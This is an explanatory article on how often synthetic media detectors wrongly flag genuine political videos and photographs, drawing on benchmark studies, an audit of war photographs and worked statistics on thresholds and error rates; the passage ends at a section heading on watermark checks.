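# How often synthetic media detectors flag genuine political speech

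## What is a false positive when a detector judges political speech?

Synthetic media are videos, images, voice recordings and texts that AI has generated. A synthetic media detector is software that scores how likely an item is to be AI-generated. Platforms, fact-checkers and newsrooms use detectors to find fabricated material, including fake videos of politicians. Detectors also flag some real speeches, photographs and statements as AI-generated, an error researchers call a false positive.

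In a hypothetical case, a voter at the back of a dim hall films a candidate promising to close a bus depot, four days before a mayoral election. The phone is old, the picture shakes, and the app compresses the video again on upload. The platform's detector gives the clip a score of 0.71. The platform flags everything that scores 0.5 or more, so it flags this genuine clip, and a moderator must decide whether to remove it, label it or leave it up. Meanwhile the candidate, who regrets the promise, is telling reporters that the video is fake.

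The score's meaning depends on how the software calculated it and on what else the platform screens. It does not mean that the clip has a 71% chance of being AI-generated.

### How detectors reach a verdict

Most detectors are classifiers. Developers train a program on thousands of labeled genuine and AI-generated examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its scores separate the two groups. Ali (2026) tested one image classifier trained on 60,000 images of each kind in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) give the usual formula in *CivicBench*, a benchmark of political video. The software turns a clip x into a list of numbers e(x) and computes a score s(x) = w·e(x) + b, where w and b come from training. It flags the clip when s(x) is at or above the threshold τ.

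A classifier learns whatever happened to separate human from synthetic examples in its training data. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, trained the same language model, RoBERTa, on two different collections of text and ran both versions on 1,199 news articles by human journalists. The version trained on question-and-answer pairs flagged 43.37% of the articles, while the version trained on a more varied collection flagged one article, or 0.08%. Morloher and colleagues also found that "If", "interested" and "questions" were among the words that most pushed AI texts toward a flag, because chatbots tend to end with an offer of help. Many campaign press releases also end with such an offer.

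Statistical tests work on text and need no labeled examples. They use a language model, which is software that predicts the next word, to measure how predictable each word in the text is. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) covers several such measures. Log likelihood averages the probabilities the model gave to the words actually used, rank is how far down the model's list of guesses each word stood, and entropy is how uncertain the model was before each word. The tests are based on the assumption that machines choose predictable words more often than people do. But stock phrases are also predictable, and political statements contain many of them.

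Watermark checks look for an invisible mark that some AI tools put into their output. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, which has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. An encoder slightly alters a finished AI image, and a decoder later scores any image for traces of that alteration. To set the threshold, Gowal and colleagues score n unmarked images. For a new image, they count how many of the n score at least as high, add one, and divide by n + 1. If they flag only images with a result of 0.001 or less, they will flag at most 0.1% of unmarked images. The smallest possible result is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing that limit requires at least 999 unmarked images. Borderline images can go into a third category with no verdict.

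A watermark check detects only whether a file carries a mark, which is narrower than what the other two methods test. A missing mark proves little, since many generators add none. Ali ran OpenAI's SynthID check on 200 images from its GPT-Image-2 model that users had posted on the social network X in April 2026 and found the mark in only 36, apparently because OpenAI had started marking partway through the month. A genuine photograph can also carry the mark if someone has retouched it with an AI tool.

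### Counting the errors

Suppose the platform in the invented case screens 1,000 political clips, of which 100 are AI-generated, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate, which some researchers call the false alarm rate, is the share of genuine clips that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The detection rate, which some call the true positive rate, is the share of AI-generated clips that it flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are AI-generated, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The base rate is the share of all screened clips that are AI-generated, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

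A 5% false positive rate means that the detector flags 5% of genuine clips, not that 5% of its flags are wrong. In the table, 36% of flags are wrong, and that share grows as AI-generated clips become rarer. With only 10 such clips in the 1,000, the same detector would catch 8 and flag about 50 genuine ones, and precision would fall to 14%. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), on AI use in academic peer review, gives the same calculation at a larger scale. With violations in 1% of submissions and a 5% false positive rate, the detector flags 990 compliant submissions and 160 violations. A platform is in the same position during an election campaign in which genuine posts far outnumber fakes.

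Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5% in the table, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of items in the test. The classifier that flagged 43.37% of human-written news articles had an accuracy of 89%, because three quarters of the texts in Morloher and colleagues' test were AI-generated and it got nearly all of those right. If only one text in ten were AI-generated, the same error rates would give an accuracy of about 61%.

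### Moving the threshold

Raising a detector's threshold makes it flag fewer genuine items but miss more AI-generated ones. Cakiroglu and colleagues ran detectors on 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. At the threshold carried over from its training, one detector flagged 35.1% of them. When they raised the threshold until it flagged 5% of the real clips, it caught only 18.2% of the AI-generated ones. Its scores barely separated the two groups, so no threshold would have made it useful.

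Ali's tests, which used no political images, show the same trade-off across different classifiers. One classifier flagged 1 of 2,000 genuine photos and caught 7.5% of the AI images. Another caught 85% of the AI images and flagged 16.8% of the genuine photos. Requiring at least two of three classifiers to agree flagged 1.7% of the genuine photos and still caught 69.5% of the AI images. That looks like a better trade-off, but Ali did not compare it with a single classifier at a stricter threshold. The genuine photos also all dated from 2014 or earlier, before phones routinely processed pictures with AI.

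Someone has to choose a detector's threshold before it sees the material it will judge. *SENTRA* (2025), a paper on a text detector, reports that it is useful to pick a false positive rate and tune the threshold on web pages from before GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, since people almost certainly wrote those pages. Published accuracy figures often rest on an easier procedure. For example, *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), an image detection paper, reports accuracy at the threshold that best separated real from AI images in the test set itself. A platform can't set its threshold this way because it doesn't know in advance which uploads are real, so it should expect lower accuracy.

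To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI-generated item higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

A detector can have a high AUC and still be unusable at any threshold a platform would accept. If 2% of genuine clips, say the darkest and shakiest, score above every fake and the rest score below every fake, the AUC is 0.98. But a platform that insists on a false positive rate of 1% has to set its threshold inside that top 2%, where the detector catches no fakes. Similarly, in *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for text detectors, some detectors kept a respectable AUC while catching almost nothing at a 1% false positive rate.

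More often, the problem is a badly placed threshold. Morloher and colleagues' better classifier had an AUC of .908 on Wikipedia introductions and flagged 339 of the 2,000 human-written ones (16.95%). On news articles its AUC was .995, close to perfect, but at the same threshold it missed half the AI texts. In *REALIS* (2026), an image benchmark, the share of real images that detectors flagged at one fixed threshold ranged from under 1% to 59%. LASTED, one of the detectors least likely to flag an image, had an AUC of .81 but caught only 12% of the AI images. The detection rate at a stated false positive rate is therefore the informative figure for deciding whether to remove content.

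### Three events that go by the same name

All these rates count genuine items that a detector flags. People also say "false positive" when a detector flags genuine content that someone has touched up with AI, and when a platform removes AI-made content that was lawful or harmless.

In the strict sense, a false positive is a flag on genuine content. A clip is still genuine after compression, cropping or format conversion, which almost everything on a social network has gone through. An opponent can also deliberately cause a false positive by making tiny changes to real footage until a detector flags it, a tactic Cakiroglu and colleagues call framing.

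Light AI edits are harder to classify. Suppose the voter's phone had used AI to brighten the dim hall. The pixels would be altered even though the candidate really said the words. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, a NewsGuard audit, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) used AI tools to improve the lighting and blur the background in 15 news photos related to the Iran war. Of five detectors, the most lenient flagged 27% of the retouched photos, and the strictest, ScamAI, flagged 93%. ScamAI treats any AI filter as manipulation, according to its co-founder. Sightengine's founder said its base model is meant to catch images that are fully generated or heavily edited. Each company can therefore count its own verdicts as correct, and a published error rate means little unless the vendor says whether it counts light AI edits as manipulation.

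Social media users cited a 96.9% score from the detector Hive as proof that a café video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was AI-generated and that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues confirmed that the video was authentic and suspect that a slight background blur caused Hive to flag it.

Raising the threshold does not necessarily stop a detector from flagging human work that AI has lightly edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the text detector Pangram flagged about 80% of human-written research abstracts that AI had lightly polished, and this share barely changed as the threshold rose from 0.4 to 0.6. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues expect the line between cosmetic and meaningful edits to be hard to draw, partly because photo apps apply AI touch-ups that users do not notice.

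Some edited images are hard to classify as either genuine or synthetic. AFP (2026), the French news agency, examined a widely shared photo of a US pilot who had parachuted into Kuwait and found Google's SynthID watermark in it. The event appears to have been real, and AFP found an earlier, blurry copy that detection tools classified as genuine. The sharpened copy preserved the main facts of the scene but falsely showed the pilot with four fingers on each hand.

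A detector is correct to flag AI-made content even when that content is lawful or harmless, such as a campaign's labeled cartoon of its candidate or a comedian's parody using a clone of a politician's voice. If a platform removes the content, the mistake is treating the flag as grounds for removal. In the 1,000 clips above, suppose that 30 of the 100 AI-generated ones are of this kind and that the detector catches them at the same rate as the rest. Automatic removal would then take down 45 genuine clips, 24 harmless AI-made ones and 56 that the platform had reason to remove. Fewer than half of the removals would be justified, although precision is still 64%.

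*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* proposes starting from the rule, listing what it permits, and measuring how often the detector flags permitted material. A detector gets no credit for catching forbidden uses if it also flags permitted ones. Flagging the brightened clip or the labeled cartoon would be an error under a ban on deceptive impersonation, but not under a duty to label all AI involvement.

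### What a clean test proves

Two of the five tools in the NewsGuard audit, Hive and Sightengine, flagged none of the 15 unedited photos. That is a good result, but with so few photos it is still compatible with a false positive rate of 18%.

If a detector's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it flags none of n genuine items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with side effects in early drug trials. If the true rate were any higher, a test of that size would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time. For samples above about 30, the formula is very close to 3/n, a shortcut medical researchers call the "rule of three", as in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. If a detector flags none of 300 genuine clips, we can therefore be 95% confident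 only that its false positive rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 genuine clips with no errors.

Ali applied the same caution to the SynthID check, which found no mark in 200 genuine photos. Ali put the upper limit on the false positive rate at 1.83%, a little above 3/n because the method splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. The limit matters because a detector can make no errors on a small sample and still make some on a larger one. One classifier in that study flagged none of those 200 photos but one of the full 2,000.

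The rule assumes that the items are independent of one another and resemble what the platform will screen. Thirty clips from one rally share a camera, a hall and a speaker, so they provide much less evidence than thirty clips from thirty rallies. Cakiroglu and colleagues cut their 2,632 real clips from 1,324 videos, so they calculated their margins of error by video. The relevant sample size is also the number of test clips of the kind in dispute. If a vendor tests 3,000 genuine clips without an error, and 30 of them are dark, shaky phone videos, the test supports a false positive rate below 0.1% overall, but only below about 10% for clips like the one from the bus depot meeting.

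## How often do detectors flag genuine political video?

Detectors flag roughly one in ten genuine clips of official political events, even at thresholds that should limit the rate to one in twenty. That estimate comes from CivicBench, which Cakiroglu and colleagues released in November 2026. Rates are often higher for videos whose authenticity people already doubt. They also seem higher for amateur phone footage, though there is little evidence and none of it covers political video.

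### Official footage

The 2,632 genuine clips in CivicBench are each four seconds long. Of these, 720 come from the White House, 588 from the US State Department, 309 from the US Senate, 150 from the Kremlin and 27 from the legislatures of Venezuela and Brazil. The other 838 come from recordings of demonstrations on Wikimedia Commons. The set includes 891 clips of speeches, 806 of protests, 599 of briefings and 336 of legislative sessions. CivicBench also has 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians, which eight open video models made from the same 1,350 prompts.

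An early version of the collection of genuine footage included 129 clips that showed only title cards. Some published detectors scored these cards, which are common in campaign videos, as AI-generated. A final check also removed 14 clips of AI-animated portraits that the White House had uploaded, so an official source does not guarantee that a clip is genuine.

Cakiroglu and colleagues trained the detectors on AIGVDBench, a general video collection with 10,000 genuine clips and about 5,000 generated ones. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of the genuine clips there, then ran it unchanged on the political clips. Five of the detectors in the table below are published methods that look at different things:

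- The CLIP probe judges the visual features of individual frames.
- ReStraV tracks how such features change from frame to frame.
- STREAM reads the compressed video file itself.
- STREAM-MV and MV-MobileNet read only the file's motion vectors, which record how blocks of the picture move between frames.

Mavali et al. and Shahjahan et al. designed their methods to withstand attacks that make tiny changes to the pixels. Tau-Anchor is Cakiroglu et al.'s own detector.

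| Share of genuine clips flagged | All | White House | State Dept. | US Senate | Kremlin | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe | 10.6% | 6.6% | 23.4% | 13.3% | 10.7% | 4.1% |
| ReStraV | 15.1% | 18.9% | 25.9% | 17.5% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| STREAM | 14.0% | 13.2% | 19.5% | 14.6% | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| STREAM-MV | 11.4% | 12.5% | 15.9% | 7.5% | 18.0% | 7.9% |
| MV-MobileNet | 12.0% | 8.3% | 20.6% | 11.4% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
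| Mavali and colleagues' method | 35.1% | 19.2% | 91.5% | 45.1% | 56.7% | 1.9% |
| Shahjahan and colleagues' method | 37.0% | 27.5% | 22.2% | 45.1% | 38.0% | 52.9% |
| Tau-Anchor | 6.4% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 11.4% | 12.0% | 4.7% |

The five published detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the genuine clips, two to three times the intended 5%. The margin of error is about ±1.5 percentage points. The detectors flagged 15.9% to 25.9% of State Department footage. These rates are for unaltered clips, and framing can push them much higher.

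The two worst results came from methods built to resist attacks, but that resistance does not by itself cause false positives. The method of Mavali and colleagues runs on top of an encoder, a general image model that turns each frame into a list of numbers. With the encoder in the table, it flagged nine in ten State Department briefings and almost no demonstrations. With two other encoders, it flagged 13.8% and 10.7% of the genuine clips, rates similar to those of the published detectors.

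The verdicts of Shahjahan and colleagues' method depend on the hardware it runs on. When Cakiroglu and colleagues ran it on 100 random clips with two models of graphics chip, the verdicts differed for five clips. A campaign that appealed a flag could therefore get a different verdict from the same software on another machine.

Tau-Anchor came closest to its target, flagging 6.4% of genuine clips. When every threshold was reset so that each detector flagged 5% of the genuine political clips, Tau-Anchor caught 77.9% of the generated clips, and no published or attack-resistant method caught more than 39.4%. Most of that advantage comes from retraining part of a robust encoder on attacked clips. A version with the same encoder and a standard training method did nearly as well, flagging 6.6% of genuine clips at its original threshold.

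Results also depend on the training data. When Cakiroglu and colleagues trained Tau-Anchor on GenVidBench, whose fakes come from 2023 models, its detection rate on the political clips fell to 29.9%. A platform using the method would need to keep its training fakes up to date to get results like those in the table.

A second, much smaller set of official footage supports the same conclusion. Cakiroglu and colleagues ran twelve detectors on 71 genuine official statements from DF26, a separate 2026 collection of genuine and generated video. They set the thresholds to flag 5% of all the genuine clips in DF26. Every detector flagged more than 5% of the official statements, ranging from 7% (five clips) to 18% (13 clips). Tau-Anchor flagged 10%.

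With only 71 clips, the ranking of the detectors means little. Still, all six published detectors did worse than chance on the DF26 fakes generated from text alone, with AUCs between .16 and .46.

### Why a threshold set on other video fails

A threshold that flags 5% of one collection of genuine clips can flag 15% of another because the scores differ between collections. If the scores of genuine training clips follow a bell curve, the 5% threshold lies 1.64 standard deviations above their average. If genuine political clips score 0.4 standard deviations higher on average, 10.7% of them cross the threshold, and if they score 0.6 higher, 14.8% do. Differences this modest would produce the results of all five published detectors, while the 35.1% for Mavali and colleagues' method would require a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Actual scores need not follow a bell curve, but the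 same effect occurs in any distribution with many clips just below the threshold.

A platform that reset a detector's threshold using genuine political clips would catch fewer fakes. At thresholds that flagged 5% of the CivicBench clips, the CLIP probe caught 36.4% of the fakes, STREAM 30.9% and MV-MobileNet 8.6%. ReStraV caught 0.9%, a smaller share than it flagged of the genuine clips. STREAM had caught 93% of the fakes at the same false positive rate on the general collection that Cakiroglu and colleagues trained it on.

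Resetting Tau-Anchor's threshold to flag exactly 5% of all the political clips also left its errors unevenly spread. It flagged 9.7% of the Senate clips and 2.9% of the White House clips. At the original threshold, it flagged Kremlin footage more than three times as often as White House footage. That comparison rests on 150 clips from 75 Kremlin videos, and the two governments' footage differs in age and production. But whatever the cause of the difference, a platform that removed everything Tau-Anchor flagged would take down one government's genuine speeches more often than another's.

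### Why legislatures and briefings fare worst

Tau-Anchor makes the most errors on legislatures, and four of the five published detectors make the most on State Department briefings. Cakiroglu and colleagues did not test why, but their results suggest that some detectors respond partly to the kind of scene, whether or not the clip is genuine. At the reset threshold, Tau-Anchor flagged 90.7% of the generated legislature clips but only 58.4% of the generated protests. It also flagged 9.7% of the genuine Senate clips but only 3.7% of the genuine demonstrations. Its scores therefore seem to be higher for people speaking in a chamber than for crowds in a street.

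The same pattern was more extreme with Mavali and colleagues' method, which flagged 91.5% of the genuine briefings at its original threshold. At the reset threshold, it caught 32.1% of generated briefings but only 1.3% of generated protests.

The source of the footage is another possible explanation. Nearly all the briefings come from the State Department by way of the Internet Archive, and no other group of clips does, so a detector could be responding to how the archive or the department processed its files. On-screen graphics might also raise a genuine clip's score, since many generated news scenes have invented captions. Most Senate clips carry the logo of the broadcaster C-SPAN. Separating these explanations would require briefings and legislative sessions from many broadcasters, which CivicBench lacks because most broadcast news is under copyright.

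Frame rate matters for detectors that measure change over time. Before scoring a clip, the software reduces it to 11 frames at about eight frames per second. It takes every k-th frame, where k is the original frame rate divided by eight, rounded to the nearest whole number. It takes every third frame of a 24-frame-per-second clip, which gives exactly eight per second, and every fourth frame of a 30-frame-per-second clip, which gives 7.5. The genuine clips ended up at 6 to 10 frames per second, while nearly all the generated ones were at 8.

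The sampling rate alone separates the two groups with an AUC of .895, though it is unrelated to what the camera recorded. It affects the scores of both ReStraV and D3, a detector that needs no training. ReStraV's AUC was .594 against White House clips sampled at exactly eight frames per second and .298 against the other White House clips. In effect, ReStraV scored White House footage sampled at 7.5 frames per second as though a model had generated it.

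However, frame rate made much less difference for clips of demonstrations, where no detector's AUC changed by more than .12. So the sampling rate explains part of the poor results of detectors that rely on motion, but little of the false positives from the CLIP probe or Tau-Anchor. Still, someone editing a genuine clip for a new platform may inadvertently change its frame rate, which could change some detectors' verdicts.

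### Compression and re-uploading

Detectors may mistake the artifacts of repeated compression for signs of AI, but the effect was small on good official footage. The genuine clips in CivicBench come from videos at least 1,280 pixels wide that had already been compressed, while a video generator encodes its output once at a lower resolution. To remove that difference, Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded 924 genuine clips the way a generator would, and no detector's AUC changed by more than .05.

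Nine of the eleven detectors did slightly worse after the change. This may be because extra compression makes genuine clips look a little more like fakes, but the 924 clips were also a different mix from the full set.

Cakiroglu and colleagues then imitated an upload to a platform. When they re-encoded clips at a standard quality setting, STREAM flagged about 1% of the genuine clips it had previously passed. In a harsher test, they shrank each clip to 360 pixels high, compressed it heavily and enlarged it again. Tau-Anchor then flagged 5% of about 40 genuine clips (about two), and the version trained with the standard method flagged 13% (about five). These counts are too small to show whether the harsher treatment raised the rate.

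Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, found similar stability in political material from social media. They applied JPEG compression, blur, rotation, and changes of color and brightness to images and video frames, and most detectors' AUCs changed by less than 10%. They suggest that the files had already been processed so much that a little more made no difference. This suggests that one more upload would do little harm, but it doesn't show that earlier uploads did none, since none of the files was in its original condition.

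### Videos that people had already questioned

Official footage poses less of a problem because few people run a detector on an ordinary press briefing. Lin and colleagues tested detectors on disputed material from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which collects political images and videos, mostly from the United States, that are AI-generated, crudely edited, or genuine but suspected of being fake. Ten outside annotators labeled 232 images and 173 videos, and researchers who specialize in political deepfakes then checked the doubtful ones against fact-checks and context.

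Lin and colleagues don't report false positive rates, so these have to be worked out from accuracy and the "false acceptance rate", the share of fakes that a tool passed as real. They read the commercial detector Hive's high false acceptance rate, 65.96%, as a tendency to flag real videos, but it means that Hive passed about two-thirds of the fakes as real. A model that called every item fake scored zero on the same measure.

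The number of genuine videos is also uncertain. The paper gives 27, but the model that labeled all 173 videos fake was correct on 81.5% of them, which implies 141 fake and 32 genuine videos. The other tools' results fit those numbers too.

Hive's accuracy of 44.51% means 77 correct verdicts out of 173. It missed 65.96% of the 141 fakes, or 93, so it caught 48. The other 29 correct verdicts were on the 32 genuine videos, so it flagged the remaining 3. The same steps give the rest of the table.

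| Tool, September 2025 | Genuine videos flagged | Fake videos caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (paid) | 2 of 32 (6%) | 63% |
| Hive (paid) | 3 of 32 (9%) | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (paid) | 6 of 32 (19%) | 72% |
| Qwen-VL-Max (paid) | 8 of 32 (25%) | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (paid) | 10 of 32 (31%) | 75% |
| AI or Not (paid) | 19 of 32 (59%) | 83% |
| Six free vision-language models | 20 to 32 of 32 (63–100%) | 77–100% |
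| Twelve academic detectors | 21 to 28 of 28 (75–100%) | 92–98% |

Hive and AI or Not are dedicated detectors. GPT-5, Claude, Qwen and Gemini are general AI models that accept images. Lin and colleagues asked them for the probability that a frame was AI-generated. The six free models work the same way but are smaller and older. The academic detectors analyze only faces, so they skipped videos in which the software found no face.

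Every paid tool flagged fewer genuine videos than any free tool, usually by a wide margin, though AI or Not came close. The free tools caught more fakes, mostly because they labeled nearly every video fake. This lowered their accuracy only a little because about four in five of the videos were fake. No tool, paid or free, got more videos right than flagging every video would have.

Some of the false positives come from the way the researchers combined frames. For the general AI models and the academic detectors, they scored ten frames from each video. If any frame scored above 0.5, they averaged only the frames above 0.5, so one such frame was enough to flag the video. If a tool flagged 10% of genuine frames at random, it would flag 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of genuine videos.

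Frames from one video resemble each other, so the true inflation would be smaller. The academic detectors also took the highest score among all the faces in a frame, so a video of a rally with many visible faces had more chances to be flagged than one of a speaker alone at a podium. Hive and AI or Not avoided both problems because each returned one verdict for the whole video.

Two detectors from a US defense research program flagged none of the genuine videos, but one caught 4 of 143 fakes and the other caught none.

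The commercial tools did better on images. By the same calculation, Hive and AI or Not each flagged 1 of 32 genuine political images, and Reality Defender, the most accurate tool overall, flagged 4. AI or Not thus flagged 3% of genuine images, compared with 59% of genuine videos. The academic detectors flagged between 6 and 15 of the 15 genuine images in which they found a face.

All of these samples are small. Hive's 3 flags out of 32 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 25%. The companies also update their tools often, so results from September 2025 may not describe the current versions. Still, the gap between paid and free tools is hard to attribute to chance. A voter who wants to check a video will probably start with a free tool.

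A larger collection from the year before gives a firmer estimate for disputed video in general. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,036 videos, 1,820 audio recordings and 1,975 images, mostly submitted to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service first used by journalists and fact-checkers. It includes political speeches and debates but is not limited to politics. It covers 52 languages, and every image and video contains a realistic face. All of the material dates from 2024, and Chandra and colleagues tested the detector versions available that December.

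Among the 22 commercial models tested, the best one for video caught 77% of the 964 fakes in the collection, and 77% of the videos it flagged were fake. It therefore flagged about 964 videos in all, including roughly 220 of the 1,072 genuine ones, a false positive rate of about 21%. The same calculation for the best audio model gives about 7%.

The paper's figures imply that about 1% of genuine images were flagged as fake, if its table has swapped the counts of genuine and fake images. The reported accuracy of 82% fits the figures only if those counts are reversed.

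Mislabeled videos can't explain much of the 21%. When a senior member of the labeling team rechecked 243 videos, the two labels differed on genuine versus fake for only 2.1%. The audio figure is less certain because the team used commercial detectors to help decide some labels. When no source settled whether a recording was fake, the team labeled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two detectors flagged it. Some genuine recordings that detectors wrongly flagged may therefore be labeled fake, and those errors would go uncounted.

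Open-source video detectors did worse. The best of them, GenConViT, had an AUC of .63, compared with .96 on the academic datasets its developers had used. Its results imply that it flagged about 30% of the genuine videos. After Chandra and colleagues trained it further on 60% of the collection, it flagged about 16% of the genuine videos in the rest. Training on the right kind of material also helped Tau-Anchor.

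People submit the videos they find hard to judge, so a collection like this has more confusing genuine material than a random sample of uploads. The 21% rate is therefore more relevant to clips that users report or journalists ask about, which are often at the center of a political dispute. It should not be applied to everything a platform screens.

### Phone footage, and what people add

None of these tests isolates amateur phone video, the kind the voter shot at the bus depot meeting. The closest evidence comes from videos with no political content. For *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) asked volunteers to film themselves at home on their own devices, doing everyday things such as drinking coffee or opening a closet. The researchers then used five face-swapping programs to make fakes from these recordings.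 Their dataset, CharadesDF, contains 500 genuine videos and 500 fakes.

They compared it with 1,000 videos from DF40, a standard benchmark of YouTube clips in which people mostly face the camera in good light. Ninety-five detectors, trained on other videos, judged both sets. Two hundred people, 100 for each set, also rated 60 videos each on a five-point scale from authentic to deepfake.

| Share of correct verdicts | YouTube clips | Home videos |
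|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People's ratings pooled | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors' scores pooled | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

On home videos, the average detector was barely better than chance, and pooling all 95 detectors raised accuracy only to 60.7%. Most of the pool's errors were false positives. If about half the videos it scored were genuine, its accuracy and F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, imply that it flagged roughly 60% of the genuine home videos and about 19% of the genuine YouTube clips. Pooled human ratings labeled about 9% of the genuine YouTube clips as fake.

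People and detectors also made different kinds of confident mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues counted a mistake as confident when the score was off by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. On home videos, the pooled detectors made seven such mistakes, all genuine videos flagged as fake, and the pooled people made eight, all fakes they took for real. On the YouTube clips, people made 19 confident mistakes, 14 of them missed fakes, and the detectors made one, a genuine clip flagged as fake. No video produced a confident mistake from both groups, though the counts are small.

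Postiglione and colleagues averaged the pooled human score and the pooled detector score with equal weight. The combination made no confident mistakes on either set. On the YouTube clips, it was also more accurate than people or detectors alone, and it called only about 6% of the genuine clips fake. On the home videos, it was 92.4% accurate, against 92.8% for people alone, but it eliminated the confident errors that had made up 1% of people's verdicts. For amateur footage, the software was useful mainly as a check on human verdicts and would have done great damage on its own.

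The detectors' poor results on phone footage as a whole are better established than the reasons for them. Both people and detectors were more accurate on YouTube clips with larger faces. The detectors did worse on noisy pictures in both sets of videos, while blur had no clear effect. On home videos, they did slightly worse on brighter footage, though one might expect dim footage to be harder. All the measured features together explained only 9% to 14% of the variation in the average detector's accuracy. That analysis also mixed genuine and fake videos, so it can't show that any one feature raises the false positive rate.

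A detector's high confidence is also a weak safeguard against false flags. On a scale where 0.5 is a guess and 1 is certainty, the detectors' average confidence on home videos was 0.815 when they were right and 0.798 when they were wrong. People averaged 0.901 when right and 0.767 when wrong. A platform that acted only on a detector's most confident flags would therefore still act against many genuine videos, while a moderator who is unsure has reason to ask for a second opinion. In the study, the pooled human verdict on a home video combined about six ratings on average.

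## How often are genuine photographs flagged, and does light AI retouching count?

Detectors make fewer mistakes on genuine photographs than on genuine video (Lin et al.; Chandra et al.). Much of that advantage disappears when someone uses AI to brighten a picture or blur its background, as campaign staff might before posting it.

### NewsGuard's test of war photographs

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran the most direct recent test on news photographs. In late April and early May 2026, Blachez and colleagues chose the 15 Iran war pictures for their audit from sources including Reuters, the Associated Press, the New York Times, the Guardian and Google Earth. They made a light edit of each picture and a heavy one that changed its meaning, for example by showing a missile sinking a ship or smoke over a nuclear site. They edited five pictures with ChatGPT, five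 with Gemini and five with Grok.

All 45 images were run through the free or cheapest version of five detectors, and any score of 50% or more was counted as a flag.

| Detector | Unedited pictures flagged | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (7%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
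| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |

Hive's last figure is uncertain because NewsGuard gives it as both nine pictures and 73.33%, which would be eleven. The five tools got 10 of 75 verdicts on unedited pictures wrong (13.33%), and ScamAI made six of those errors.

Fifteen pictures are too few to rank the tools closely. Hive and Sightengine made no errors, but their true error rates could still be as high as 18%. ScamAI made six, so its true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 68%. ScamAI is probably worse than Hive, though. The two tools disagreed on six unedited pictures, and ScamAI was wrong every time. If they were equally prone to error, the same tool would be wrong in all six disagreements only once in 32 tests. The same calculation for ZeroGPT's three errors gives one in four, so those errors may be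 due to chance.

With Lin and colleagues' political images included, Hive wrongly flagged 1 of 47 genuine images and AI or Not wrongly flagged 2. The two tests took place months apart, possibly on different versions of the software. Even with the combined sample, Hive's true error rate on genuine images could be about 11%.

The two tools with no false positives also caught the fewest heavily altered pictures. Sightengine missed two thirds of them, so it may have avoided false positives only because it flags few pictures. AI or Not did best on unedited and heavily altered pictures combined, with one false positive and no missed heavy edits, but it also flagged 13 of the 15 light edits.

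Vendors mostly attribute these false positives to the photographs themselves. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that detectors generally need high resolution to recognize a real image. AI or Not's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, also pointed to low image quality. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, listed resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and added that pictures from conflict zones often combine several of these.

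These explanations are plausible, but NewsGuard's audit can't confirm them because it did not vary resolution or lighting. If they are right, campaign pictures have the same problem. A phone picture of an evening rally has harsh stage lights, deep shadows and motion blur, and the platform compresses it on upload, so its quality may well be lower than that of anything a news agency would publish.

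The vendors' published accuracy figures don't help much either. ScamAI's website lists a general detection accuracy of 95.3%, but the tool was right about only 9 of the 15 unedited pictures. AI or Not's figure of 98.9% comes from an academic dataset. Using several tools doesn't solve the problem, because at least one of the five disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images.

### Why a watermark check should make fewer mistakes

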